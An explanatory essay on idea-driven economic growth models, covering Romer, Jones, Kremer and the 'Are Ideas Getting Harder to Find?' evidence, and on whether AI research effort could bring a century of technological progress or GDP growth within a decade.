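# Ideas as the bottleneck of economic growth, and whether AI could bring a century of growth in a decade

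## What does it mean for ideas to drive growth, and what would a century in a decade be?

Economic growth is a rise in the quantity and quality of the goods and services a society produces. Economists usually measure it with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces for final use in a year. They adjust GDP for inflation and, when studying living standards, divide it by population. GDP per person is a crude measure because it misses unpaid work, leisure and how income is distributed, but over long periods it moves with most of what people mean by being better off.

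In one influential family of theories, living standards rise because people find new ideas. Better seeds, engines, drugs and ways of running a factory let the same people and machines produce more, and living standards keep rising as long as people keep finding such improvements. These theories bear on AI because it may be able to find new ideas itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) of the nonprofit Forethought, argues that advanced AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggested in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that GDP might grow by 10 to 20% a year. A person can accept the prediction about technological progress while doubting the one about GDP.

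### Growth accounting and the limits of capital

Charles Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that income per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years. At that rate, income doubles every 35 years and grows nearly twentyfold over the whole period. The steadiness is a little strange, given that electricity, cars, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that time. It is also recent. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, found the same steady growth in economies at the technological frontier, but the growth of total world output has sped up a great deal over the last 10,000 years. So the modern record alone is a poor reason to treat 2% as a ceiling.

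Growth accounting is the method economists use to split growth into its sources. In its simplest form it starts from an equation for output:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment) and L is labour. The exponents are roughly the shares of national income that go to the owners of capital and to workers. A is total factor productivity, or TFP: output per unit of combined labour and capital. For small changes the equation turns into a sum:

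growth of Y = growth of A + 0.3 × growth of K + 0.7 × growth of L

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%. Capital accounts for 0.9 points of the growth and labour for 0.7. The remaining 1.4 points are TFP growth.

Economists can't observe A directly, so they calculate it as whatever remains after they count the inputs. It therefore includes better technology, but also better management, the movement of workers into more productive firms, and errors in measuring K and L. It is still the usual measure of the level of technology, mostly because there is no better one. An invention that nobody uses adds nothing to output, and so doesn't raise TFP.

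Robert Solow and Trevor Swan independently gave the standard explanation in 1956 for why a country can't keep growing just by accumulating capital. Output jumps when each worker in a workshop gets a lathe, but a second lathe for each worker adds little. In the equation above, doubling the capital stock with the same workforce raises output by only 23%, because 2^0.3 is about 1.23. If the country invests a fixed share of its output, it then has 23% more to invest but twice as many machines wearing out. Eventually all new investment goes into replacing old machines, and capital per worker stops growing. A country that saves more will reach a higher level of income, but its income will still level off.

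A rise in A restarts the process. Better technology raises output at once, some of the extra output is invested in new capital, and that capital raises output again. With the exponents above, a 1% rise in TFP lifts output per worker by about 1.4% once capital has caught up, so TFP growth of a little over 1% a year can produce income growth of nearly 2%. Much of the historical growth of capital is therefore an effect of better technology. Even if we credit capital with everything it contributed, most of the growth in incomes must have another source. MacAskill and Moorhouse, drawing on the economic historian Gregory Clark, note that the capital stock has grown about as fast as output since the Industrial Revolution, while capital earns only about a quarter of all income.

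### Nonrivalry

Solow's model took the growth of A as given. To say where it comes from, one has to notice an odd property of ideas.

Only one farmer can plough with a tractor at a time, but every factory in the world can use the tractor's design at the same time. If a region doubles its number of farmers, it needs twice as many tractors to keep each farmer as productive as before, but the same design still suffices. Economists call the tractor rival and the design nonrival, because one factory's use of the design leaves no less of it for the others.

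The consequence for income is larger than it looks. A farmer's output depends on how many tractors there are *per farmer*, but on how good the best available design is, full stop. Income per person therefore depends on capital per person and on the total stock of ideas. If an engineer finds a way to get 10% more work from the same steel and fuel, the gain to each farmer is the same whether there are a thousand farmers or a hundred million. (Patents and secrecy can keep people from using a design, and learning to use one takes time. Neither makes it rival.)

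Growth therefore depends on the total effort that goes into finding ideas, and having more people look for them can make everybody richer. Growth models describe how research effort affects the growth of A with an equation called the idea production function. The argument doesn't require the researcher to be human. A tractor design from an AI system would be as nonrival as one from an engineer, so a large supply of AI research effort could raise the incomes of people who never use an AI system.

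### The arithmetic of a compressed century

A hundred years of growth at 2% multiplies income by 1.02^100, or about 7.2. To get the same increase in ten years, each year's growth has to match a decade of growth at 2%, which is 21.9%. A century of GDP growth in a decade therefore means growth of about 22% a year.

The numbers are smaller for technology, because TFP grows more slowly than income. MacAskill and Moorhouse take 1.25% a year as the normal rate. A century at that rate multiplies the technology level by about 3.5, as would ten years at about 13% a year.

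The growth-accounting equation connects the two figures. If TFP rose 3.5-fold in a decade and capital per worker didn't grow, output per worker would also rise 3.5-fold. If investment somehow kept pace throughout, output per worker would rise almost sixfold, or about 19% a year. The technology claim therefore implies annual GDP growth somewhere in the teens if it is meant literally, as a claim about measured TFP. It implies much less if it means a century's worth of *discoveries*, since discoveries have to be used in production before they raise TFP or output.

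Growth rates are hard to grasp intuitively. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. Growth of only 4.7% a year would make people twice as rich in fifteen years. At 16.6% a year, they would be ten times as rich in fifteen years and a hundred times as rich in thirty. The table converts some rates from this debate into years of ordinary growth.

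| Growth per year | Income after ten years (start = 1) | Years needed at 2% for the same rise |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 | 10 |
| 4.7% | 1.6 | 23 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 48 |
| 15% | 4.0 | 71 |
| 20% | 6.2 | 92 |
| 21.9% | 7.2 | 100 |
| 30% | 13.8 | 132 |
| 100% | 1,024 | 350 |

The growth rate needn't be constant. But if it starts at 2% and climbs, as it presumably would, it has to be well above the average in later years to produce the same total growth.

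### Who claims what

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the claim about technology. They conclude that if developers keep scaling AI up and nobody agrees to slow down, "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely". They also call it more likely than not. The decade is "a period of ten years that begins soon after human-AI parity", the point at which AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. They thought parity was likely within two decades, and perhaps well within one. They allow for a lag of a few years before the extra research turns into technology, which they think would delay the fast decade but not prevent it.

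A "century" here means the technological progress that would happen in a hundred years if the number of researchers kept growing at about 4% a year, roughly as it has since 1930. At that rate the research workforce would grow about fiftyfold over the century, which is a generous assumption about what humans would manage without AI.

"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates a century in a decade by imagining the past century at ten times its speed. Everything people discovered and built between 1925 and 2025 arrives by 1935. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925 and the moon landing in mid-1929. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. If political events speed up too, the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has twenty minutes to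 decide how to reply to Khrushchev.

They argue that people and institutions wouldn't speed up along with the technology. If everything sped up equally, the same history would just go by faster. In their second version of the exercise, the technology of 1925 to 2025 arrives on its actual dates, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The exercise is a vivid argument about decision-making, but it isn't evidence that the acceleration will happen. That claim rests on their estimates of AI research effort and of how much more effort the acceleration would take.

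They are somewhat loose about what counts as progress. The thought experiment uses a very broad sense that includes scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances as well as new machines, while the calculation uses TFP. Many new theorems in pure mathematics would count as a lot of progress in the broad sense but might not raise TFP for decades. In a footnote, they acknowledge part of this problem, warning that one can't simply average progress across fields to get TFP, because a sector that becomes much more productive can shrink as a share of the economy. They also expect an "industrial explosion", a very rapid expansion of factories, robots and power plants, but are careful to say that they mean physical output, not GDP.

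Dario Amodei's best-known version of the claim is narrower, covering biology and medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he predicted a "compressed 21st century", in which the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives would bring the progress that human biologists would have made in the next 50 to 100 years. He reasoned that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one major one a year, drive most progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He was very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

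Amodei was more cautious about the economy in the same essay, writing that he was less confident that AI could deliver economic growth than that it could invent technologies. He described GDP growth of 20% a year as a "dream scenario" for the developing world, with half of it coming from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* said the earlier essay had suggested that sustained growth of 10 to 20% may be possible, without limiting this to poor countries. Amodei gave the same range for "the economy" in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026, while ruling out 300%. At a summit in India that month, he raised the possibility of a "10% growth range" for the developed world, according to Business Today (2026). Moll and Imas attribute to him a figure of 10 to 15%.

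These growth rates fall short of a century of GDP growth in a decade. Ten years at 10 to 15% would bring about 48 to 71 years of ordinary growth, and ten years at 20% would bring 92. Other people in AI have suggested faster growth. Moll and Imas quote the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on growth of 30% a year or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas on an economy that doubles repeatedly in the 2030s. Davidson's threshold for "explosive growth" is also about 30% a year. Moll and Imas themselves expect AI's capabilities to keep advancing very fast, but they think 4 to 5% a year is a much more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years.

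## How do growth models turn research effort into growth?

The effect of a large supply of AI research effort on growth depends on the idea production function, whose form economists have debated since 1990. They mostly disagree about what happens when the research workforce becomes permanently larger. In one group of models, growth is permanently faster. In another, growth is faster for some decades and then returns to its old rate, but people remain richer than they would have been.

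### Growth in proportion to research

In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Romer sought to explain the growth of A, which Solow had taken as given. To do this, he had to explain how firms could pay for research. Suppose a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a hard disk drive. If competition then pushes the price of a drive down to the cost of making one more, the firm can pay its workers and lenders but never recovers the cost of the 10,000 hours, so nobody would design drives for profit. In Romer's model, the designer gets a patent, which lets it charge more than a drive costs to make.

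The patent protects only some of the design's value. Nobody else may sell the drive, but any engineer may read the patent and learn from it. In Romer's model, every researcher draws on all earlier designs for free and is more productive as a result. Inventors earn nothing for that benefit, so the market does too little research. Romer also assumed that researchers become more productive in exact proportion to the stock of designs. With S for research effort and α for a constant, that gives:

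growth of A = α × S

In Romer's model, doubling research effort permanently doubles the growth rate. Romer measured that effort by people's skills rather than their number, so an economy with a huge population but little education wouldn't grow quickly.

He wrote that unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model", because growth would slow if researchers' productivity rose any less than in proportion to A. He chose the proportional form partly because it made the algebra easy and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were shrinking.

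In *A Model of Growth through Creative Destruction* (1992), Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt reached a similar result with a model in which new products replace old ones. A firm that invents a better version of a product takes over the market and earns monopoly profits until another inventor replaces it. Each replacement improves the product by a fixed percentage, and having more researchers shortens the time between replacements. If each one is a 10% improvement and they come every five years on average, growth averages about 1.9% a year. Doubling the number of researchers cuts the average wait to two and a half years and raises growth to about 3.9%. Part of the inventor's profit is taken from the previous inventor, so firms in this model can do too much research as well as too little. Aghion and Howitt received half of the 2025 economics prize for this theory (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences,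 *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025).

### Five times the researchers, the same growth

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, tested these models against historical data. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) in 1950 and almost a million by 1987. If growth were proportional to research effort, US growth should have risen about fivefold, from around 2% a year to around 10%, but it didn't rise. TFP growth had no clear trend in the US or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan. Research had also expanded in Germany, France and Japan. The number of researchers in Japan, for example, grew from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987.

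Jones also showed how steady American growth had been. He fitted a constant growth rate to income per person between 1880 and 1929, then extended the line to 1987. It overestimated actual income that year by only about 5%. In Romer's equation, growth rises with research effort, so a 1929 forecast that used it and anticipated the spread of corporate and government laboratories would have been much less accurate.

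The statistics are less precise than this makes them sound. The 95% confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.7 percentage points to a rise of 1.9. But even a rise of 1.9 points would only have doubled the growth rate.

Counting foreign research that contributes to American growth doesn't help the proportional models, because the number of researchers rose steeply in all four countries. Measurement error is harder to dismiss. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, suspects that official counts miss a lot of research, such as the work of starting a new kind of firm. If people did more of their inventing outside laboratories in 1950 than in 1987, research effort rose less than the official counts show. But Romer's equation would fit the data only if the true increase had been close to zero.

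### The idea production function

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, kept most of Romer's model but changed the equation so that more research need not mean faster growth in the long run. The usual form is now:

growth of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

The duplication parameter, λ, measures how much progress increases when more people do research at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.75, they make only 2^0.75, or about 1.68, times as much, because some of them race each other to the same discovery or try the same dead end.

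The difficulty parameter, β, measures how much harder it gets to sustain growth as technology advances. If β is 0, a research team of fixed size keeps technology growing at a constant percentage rate, as in Romer's model, but if β is above 0, that rate falls. With β at 2.4, each doubling of the technology level divides the team's growth rate by 2^2.4, or about 5.3. Restoring the old rate would take about nine times as many researchers, rather than 5.3 times, because some of their work would be duplicated.

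β can be positive even if each researcher keeps adding as much to A as before. *Draft for comment*, an essay on this literature written for the website The Roots of Progress, compares research to a sales department. A company with five salespeople who each close $1 million of sales has to hire more of them to keep doubling its sales, even if none of them gets worse at the job. Similarly, when β = 1, each researcher always adds the same absolute amount to A, which is a shrinking percentage of A as A grows. The absolute gains shrink only when β is above 1. Some papers write φ for 1 − β, so φ is positive when past discoveries make the next absolute gain easier and negative when they make it harder.

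The equation has a steady state, in which technology grows at a constant rate. For that to happen the right-hand side must stay constant, so the rise in S^λ has to cancel the fall in A^(−β). If research effort grows at rate n, then S^λ grows at λ × n. If technology grows at rate g, then A^(−β) shrinks at β × g. Setting these equal gives:

g = λ × n / β

If λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. Research effort has to keep growing to hold technology growth steady. If it stopped growing, technology growth would fall towards zero. This model, called semi-endogenous growth, fits the evidence that contradicted the proportional models, because the number of researchers can multiply for decades while growth stays constant.

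Economists can infer only the ratio of λ to β from a long period of steady growth, so a λ of 1 with a β of 3.2 would also give 1.25% growth. The two pairs of values imply different effects from a sudden jump in research effort, because with λ at 1, doubling effort immediately doubles the rate of progress.

In this equation, growth moves towards the steady state from above or below. When technology advances unusually fast, difficulty rises faster than research effort can offset, and growth slows. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, show that growth can fail to settle in a model where old knowledge also becomes obsolete. If difficulty rises steeply enough, a burst of discovery makes new ideas so hard to find that they no longer replace the knowledge being lost. The stock of knowledge then shrinks until discovery becomes easy again, and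 the economy alternates between good and bad periods for innovation. They describe the numbers in their more erratic examples as a stress test of the theory, so the cycles are a mathematical possibility and not yet a finding about any economy.

### Level effects and growth effects

With the values above, technology growth would jump from 1.25% to 2.1% a year if a government suddenly doubled research effort and kept it at twice what it would otherwise have been. But faster progress uses up the easier improvements sooner, so half of the increase in growth would be gone after about 16 years, and growth would eventually return to 1.25%.

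The years of faster growth leave technology permanently more advanced, in the long run by a factor of 2^(λ/β). With λ/β at 0.3125, that factor is about 1.24, a gain of 24%. Economists call this a level effect rather than a growth effect, because the doubling raises the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate. A research workforce growing at 4% a year doubles about every 17 years anyway, so the government's doubling ultimately puts technology about 17 years ahead of schedule.

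With β = 0, the same doubling has a growth effect. The table compares the two cases. For β = 0, research effort is otherwise held constant, because any steady growth in effort would make the growth rate rise without limit.

| Years after research effort doubles | Gain in technology level if β = 2.4 | Gain in technology level if β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 9% |
| 25 | 14% | 24% |
| 50 | 19% | 53% |
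| 100 | 23% | 134% |
| Long run | 24% | No limit |

The two cases are hard to tell apart after ten years but very different after a hundred, which is one reason the dispute has lasted so long. The difference also matters for policy. In Jones's version, a subsidy that permanently raises the share of people doing research makes a country richer but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. Le Van and colleagues get the same result for saving and research spending.

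A level effect can still affect the growth rate for a very long time. Jones calculated how long growth takes to fall halfway from 2% back to a steady state of 1%. With β = 3, roughly the value he uses for the whole economy, it takes 14 years. With β = 0.2, his figure for computer chips, it takes 203 years, so the distinction between level and growth effects could make little practical difference to people living through that period.

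A large enough jump in research effort would be enough for a century of technological progress in ten years, even if growth fell back afterwards, so such a decade doesn't require a growth effect. AI research effort could also keep growing after the jump. If it keeps growing faster than the human research workforce did, n is higher and so is the steady-state growth rate.

Improving the quality of human researchers can't replace adding more of them indefinitely. If each year of education makes a researcher 5% more productive and everyone studies for twenty years, the workforce becomes more productive by a fixed multiple, which is another level effect. For quality to grow exponentially, people would have to learn more per hour in proportion to how much their parents knew, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that they do. But this argument depends on the length of human lives, so it doesn't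 apply to software.

### People find ideas, and ideas feed people

The share of people who do research can't rise above 100%, so in the long run human research effort can't grow faster than the population. In semi-endogenous models, population growth therefore ultimately sets the pace of technological progress. For income to grow exponentially in a model, something else in it must too. Population is a natural candidate because people produce more people, roughly in proportion to their number. Nothing comparable makes ideas or machines multiply at a constant rate.

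For most of history, better technology also increased the population. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) describes a loop in which more people find more ideas, better technology produces more food, and more food supports more people. In Kremer's simplest version, incomes stay near subsistence because population grows to absorb any surplus. Technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people, as in Romer's equation, so the population's growth rate also rises with its size. If the population first doubles in 1,000 years, the next doubling takes 500 and the one after that 250. Growth at that pace is explosive, because infinitely many doublings would fit into 2,000 years.

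No population can do that, but the acceleration was real. *Draft for comment* repeats a calculation of Romer's that shows this without historical statistics. If income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had always grown at 2% a year, it would have been a hundredth of a cent in the year 1000. That is too little to live on, so growth must once have been far slower.

Kremer found that over most of history the world's population grew faster when it was larger. Estimates of ancient populations are little better than guesses, so his other test is more interesting. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several human populations off from one another. If more people find more ideas, the larger groups should have developed more advanced technology. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania.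 The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out. This is the order the theory predicts, though five cases can't prove much, and the regions also differed in crops, animals and climate.

The loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children. Better technology still raised output, but less and less of it went to supporting a larger population, so incomes rose instead. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen by more than half. Kremer's accelerating curve fits the data fairly well up to about that decade, but not afterward.

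AI could restore the link from output to research, because extra output can buy computers that do research, whatever happens to birth rates. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model this as the automation of research tasks, and in their models the tasks that remain hard to improve can hold growth back. Even in Kremer's loop, growth accelerates only if the extra people supported by better technology add more to research than the rising difficulty of finding ideas takes away. Kremer's simplest version assumes that ideas don't get harder to find.

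### Lasting and temporary sources of American growth

Population growth explains surprisingly little of past economic growth, even if long-run growth depends on population. Jones first did the accounting for 1953 to 1993 in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), and his 2021 paper gives a rougher, updated version. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950, and he divides that growth as follows.

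| Source of growth | Percentage points per year | Can it last? |
|---|---|---|
| More education per worker | 0.5 | No: years of schooling have a limit |
| More of the population in work | 0.2 | No: the share can't pass 100% |
| Better matching of people and capital to jobs | 0.3 | No: at best there is no mismatch left |
| A larger share of workers in research | 0.7 | No: the share can't pass 100% |
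| Population growth | 0.3 | Yes, while the population grows |

The last three rows add up to TFP growth of 1.3%. That is higher than the usual figures because Jones credits better technology with the extra capital it leads to.

More than 80% of the growth therefore came from changes that must eventually stop. Jones concludes that when they do, income per person will grow by only about 0.3% a year and take more than two centuries to double. Part of the slowdown may have already begun. Schooling levelled off for Americans born in recent decades. The number of US researchers grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 but by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018, and growth in researcher numbers slowed by almost as much across the rich countries as a group. Including China and Russia removes most of this slowdown in researcher growth, though nobody knows how much Chinese research was catching up with existing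 technology and how much was advancing it.

The split is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, as Jones says. To explain about one percentage point of growth from new ideas, he assumes that a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises the technology level by a third of a percent, and that the labour force grew by 1% a year. The share of workers in research would then have to have grown by 2% a year. The figure for better matching comes mainly from one study of falling discrimination against women and Black Americans, while another study found that the allocation of resources in manufacturing had got worse.

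Errors of this kind could make the conclusion much less gloomy. If the true share of workers in research hadn't risen at all, population growth would account for the full percentage point of growth from ideas, and half of total growth would be lasting. Even then, growth per person would halve once the other sources ran out.

### A shrinking population

Even 0.3% assumes that the population keeps growing. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to remain stable. Between 2015 and 2020, the average was 1.7 in high-income countries and in China, and 2.2 in India.

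Jones's result for a shrinking population is stark. Suppose research effort falls at a constant rate η. Technology then approaches a ceiling:

highest level of A = current A × (1 + βg / (λη))^(1/β)

Here g is the current growth rate of technology. With λ = 0.75, β = 2.4, current growth of 1.25% and a research workforce that shrinks by 1% a year, the term in brackets is 5 and the ceiling is 5^(1/2.4), or 1.96, so technology would never become twice as advanced as it is today. The proportional models also have a ceiling. If β were 0, with the other numbers unchanged, it would be about 5.3 times today's level. These ceilings exist because a steadily shrinking group of researchers can do only a finite amount of research, however long it continues. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", after a book on falling birth rates, because living standards stagnate while the population dwindles.

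This is a very long-run result, and the world has a lot of unused talent. Fewer than 10 million of the world's more than 7 billion people were full-time researchers when Jones wrote, and women made up less than 12% of American inventors in 2016. He estimates that development in China, India and elsewhere could multiply the number of researchers by three or even seven. On his assumptions, that would eventually raise the technology level by 44% or 91%, which is another level effect, and could add 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to growth for a century. If AI doesn't add to research effort, or is a poor substitute for human researchers, this unused talent is roughly what is left to offset a falling birth rate.

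### Rival accounts

Some economists accept Jones's objection to Romer but not his solution. In *Growth Without Scale Effects*, Young (1998) proposed that a larger economy spreads its researchers over more products. In his model, growth depends on research effort *per product*, which can stay constant while total effort rises. Suppose the market for medicines becomes ten times as large and attracts ten times as many researchers. If firms use them to develop ten times as many drugs, patients have more drugs to choose from, but each drug has the same number of researchers as before and improves at the same rate.

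Pietro Peretto (1998) and Howitt (1999) built related models. Economists call them fully endogenous, because people's choices again affect long-run growth. If a country permanently devotes a larger share of its workforce to research, more research goes into each product and growth is permanently faster. These models fit the rise in the number of researchers as well as Jones's model does. They also fit the fact that R&D spending as a share of American GDP has changed far less since the 1960s than the number of researchers has.

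One weakness is that the number of products has to grow in exact proportion to the population. If it grows more slowly, the number of researchers per product rises and growth accelerates, which is the same prediction that counted against Romer's model. These models also need β to be 0 within each product line, but Jones argues that studies of single technologies, from computer chips to soybeans, point to a positive β there as well. That seems to me the more serious problem, because a β of 0 within product lines is the one assumption the models can't do without.

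If these models are right, a jump in AI research effort would raise growth by putting many more researchers on every existing product. Growth would stay higher until firms had created enough new products to absorb the added researchers.

In *Additive Growth* (2022), Thomas Philippon questions whether technology grows exponentially. He found that a straight line fits TFP in the US and other advanced economies better than an exponential curve does, with rare breaks where the line becomes steeper. On this view, new ideas add a roughly constant amount to technology each year instead of multiplying it. If the yearly addition is 1.25% of today's level, then in 80 years technology will have doubled and its growth rate will have halved.

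With constant research effort, the idea production function would produce the same straight line at β = 1. But research effort grew many times over in the period Philippon studied, so something else must have held the yearly additions steady, such as a higher β or a lot of duplication. His equation doesn't include research effort, so it can't show what a sudden increase in effort would do. It does imply less growth in a century. A hundred years of constant additions would multiply the technology level by 2.25, compared with about 3.5 for exponential growth at 1.25% a year. Achieving the smaller increase in a decade would take technology growth of about 8% a year, instead of 13% for the larger one.

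## Is research becoming less productive?

How much a jump in research effort would speed up technology depends on λ and β. The best-known estimates of β come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with the progress it produced in the US economy as a whole and in particular industries and firms. Effort had risen a great deal in almost every case but progress had not sped up, so research productivity had fallen. Later disputes are mostly about what that decline means and what caused it.

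### Counting researchers by what they cost

Research productivity is the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. If 100 researchers once kept crop yields growing by 2% a year and the same growth now takes 400, research productivity has fallen by three quarters. In Romer's equation, research productivity is the constant α, so a long decline is evidence against that equation.

Research effort is hard to measure because statistics usually record what firms and governments spend on R&D, which pays for equipment and materials as well as people's time. Bloom and colleagues divided this spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college to estimate how many skilled people it could have hired.

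Adjusting research spending only for inflation would have overstated the growth in research effort. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 scientists for a century while real wages grow by 2% a year. Its real spending rises about sevenfold, but it does no more research than before. Measured against that spending, research productivity would appear to collapse even if Romer's equation held exactly. Dividing spending by the wage instead gives 100 scientists throughout.

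### The US economy since the 1930s

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by average TFP growth in each decade. They measured effort by investment in what the national accounts call intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films.

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell 41-fold, or about 5.1% a year, halving about every 13 years. It rose slightly in the 1990s, when TFP growth recovered by more than research effort rose.

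These figures are enough to calculate β. The technology level rose about 3.3-fold over the period. If λ is 1, β is the power of 3.3 that gives 41:

3.3^3.1 ≈ 41

That is the published estimate of 3.1. If λ is 0.75, the 23-fold rise in effort increased effective research by a factor of only 23^0.75, or about 10.5. That leaves less to attribute to rising difficulty, so the estimate of β falls to about 2.4.

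The estimate is sensitive to the data. In the 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues put average TFP growth at about 1.5% a year, slightly lower than the final version implies, and got a β of 3.4. The calculation also attributes the whole slowdown in TFP growth to ideas becoming harder to find. If the slowdown had some other cause, such as workers and capital moving less readily to the best firms, only the 23-fold rise in effort is left to explain, and β is about 2.6 with λ at 1. β also falls, from 3.1 to about 2.5, if the statistics left out half of the research done in the 1930s but none of it later.

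### Chips, crops and medicine

In the models of Young, Peretto and Howitt, a growing number of researchers is spread across a growing number of products, so a figure for the whole economy can't refute these models. Bloom and colleagues tested them by looking at single technologies.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or grown about 35% a year. Over the same period the research effort behind it rose more than 18-fold, so research productivity fell by the same factor. The paper adds up R&D spending at 30 chip firms and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, which required deciding how much of that spending concerned Moore's law. By 2010, for example, only 8% of Intel's patents were for semiconductors. The strictest count of relevant spending gives an 8-fold fall in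 productivity, and the broadest gives a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone would give a 347-fold fall, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so the growth of its research is a poor guide to the industry's.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" compares crop yields per acre with public and private research on raising them. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, and its productivity fell 52-fold. With research on pesticides and other crop protection included, the fall for corn was only 12-fold, and research productivity rose for cotton, the one clear exception among the crops.

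The US Food and Drug Administration approves about as many new drugs a year as it did in 1970, with little trend in between, while drug companies' research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007, but it then recovered somewhat and by 2014 was down fivefold. Because a count of drugs gives minor and major ones equal weight, Bloom and colleagues also estimated the years of life saved as fewer people died of cancer and heart disease. For these estimates, they measured research effort by the number of scientific publications or clinical trials on each disease.

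In 1985, progress against cancer saved more than eight years of life per 100,000 people for each clinical trial published. By 2006, it saved just over one. But research productivity had been rising until the mid-1980s, so a field can become easier before it becomes harder. The result also depends on how research effort is measured. When effort is measured by all cancer publications instead of trials, productivity fell only 1.2-fold between 1975 and 2006, and with λ at 0.75 it didn't fall at all.

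| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.1 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Soybeans, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
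| Cotton, seed research | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Cancer, clinical trials | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |
| Sales of 469 listed firms | 3 decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 |

The last column, β, measures how much harder research gets for a given amount of progress. Research productivity in chips fell 6.8% a year, faster than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lowest β because they progressed so much. Dividing the roughly 7% annual fall in research productivity by 35% annual growth gives a β of 0.2. Chip research became less productive so quickly because demand for better chips drew in so many researchers, who used up the easier improvements.

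The table also shows why a β for one technology is a poor guide to the whole economy. If AI research effort went mainly to fields like chips, progress would last much longer than if it went mainly to fields like corn breeding.

The firm data in the last row address the objection that research per firm might have stayed constant while the number of firms grew. Bloom and colleagues followed listed companies that reported R&D spending, and measured progress by growth in sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Of the 469 firms whose sales they could track over three decades, only about 12% had rising research productivity.

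The firm-level data are the weakest part of the evidence. Young firms tend to grow fast and then slow down, whatever their researchers do. The main sample also leaves out decades in which a firm shrank. When Bloom and colleagues relaxed that rule, the number of firms doubled, and research productivity still fell between six- and eightfold. According to the blog Nintil, Böing and Hünermund (2020) applied the same method to firms in China and Germany and also found a decline.

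### Does the yardstick decide the answer?

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object that the results depend on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues treat an idea as something that raises productivity by a fixed *percentage*, such as a redesign that makes every transistor 10% smaller. But an idea could also be an improvement that makes room for a fixed *number* of extra transistors. Chips gained transistors over a million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers. On the second definition, research productivity in chips rose about 64,000-fold.

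Guzey and colleagues add that Bloom and colleagues measure progress inconsistently. For life expectancy, Bloom and colleagues count years gained, on the grounds that it has risen in a straight line since 1950. For crop yields, they count percentage increases, even though yields have also risen in roughly a straight line. Guzey and colleagues suspect that the method guarantees its result. If researchers always define ideas so that past progress looks like a steady flow of them, research productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

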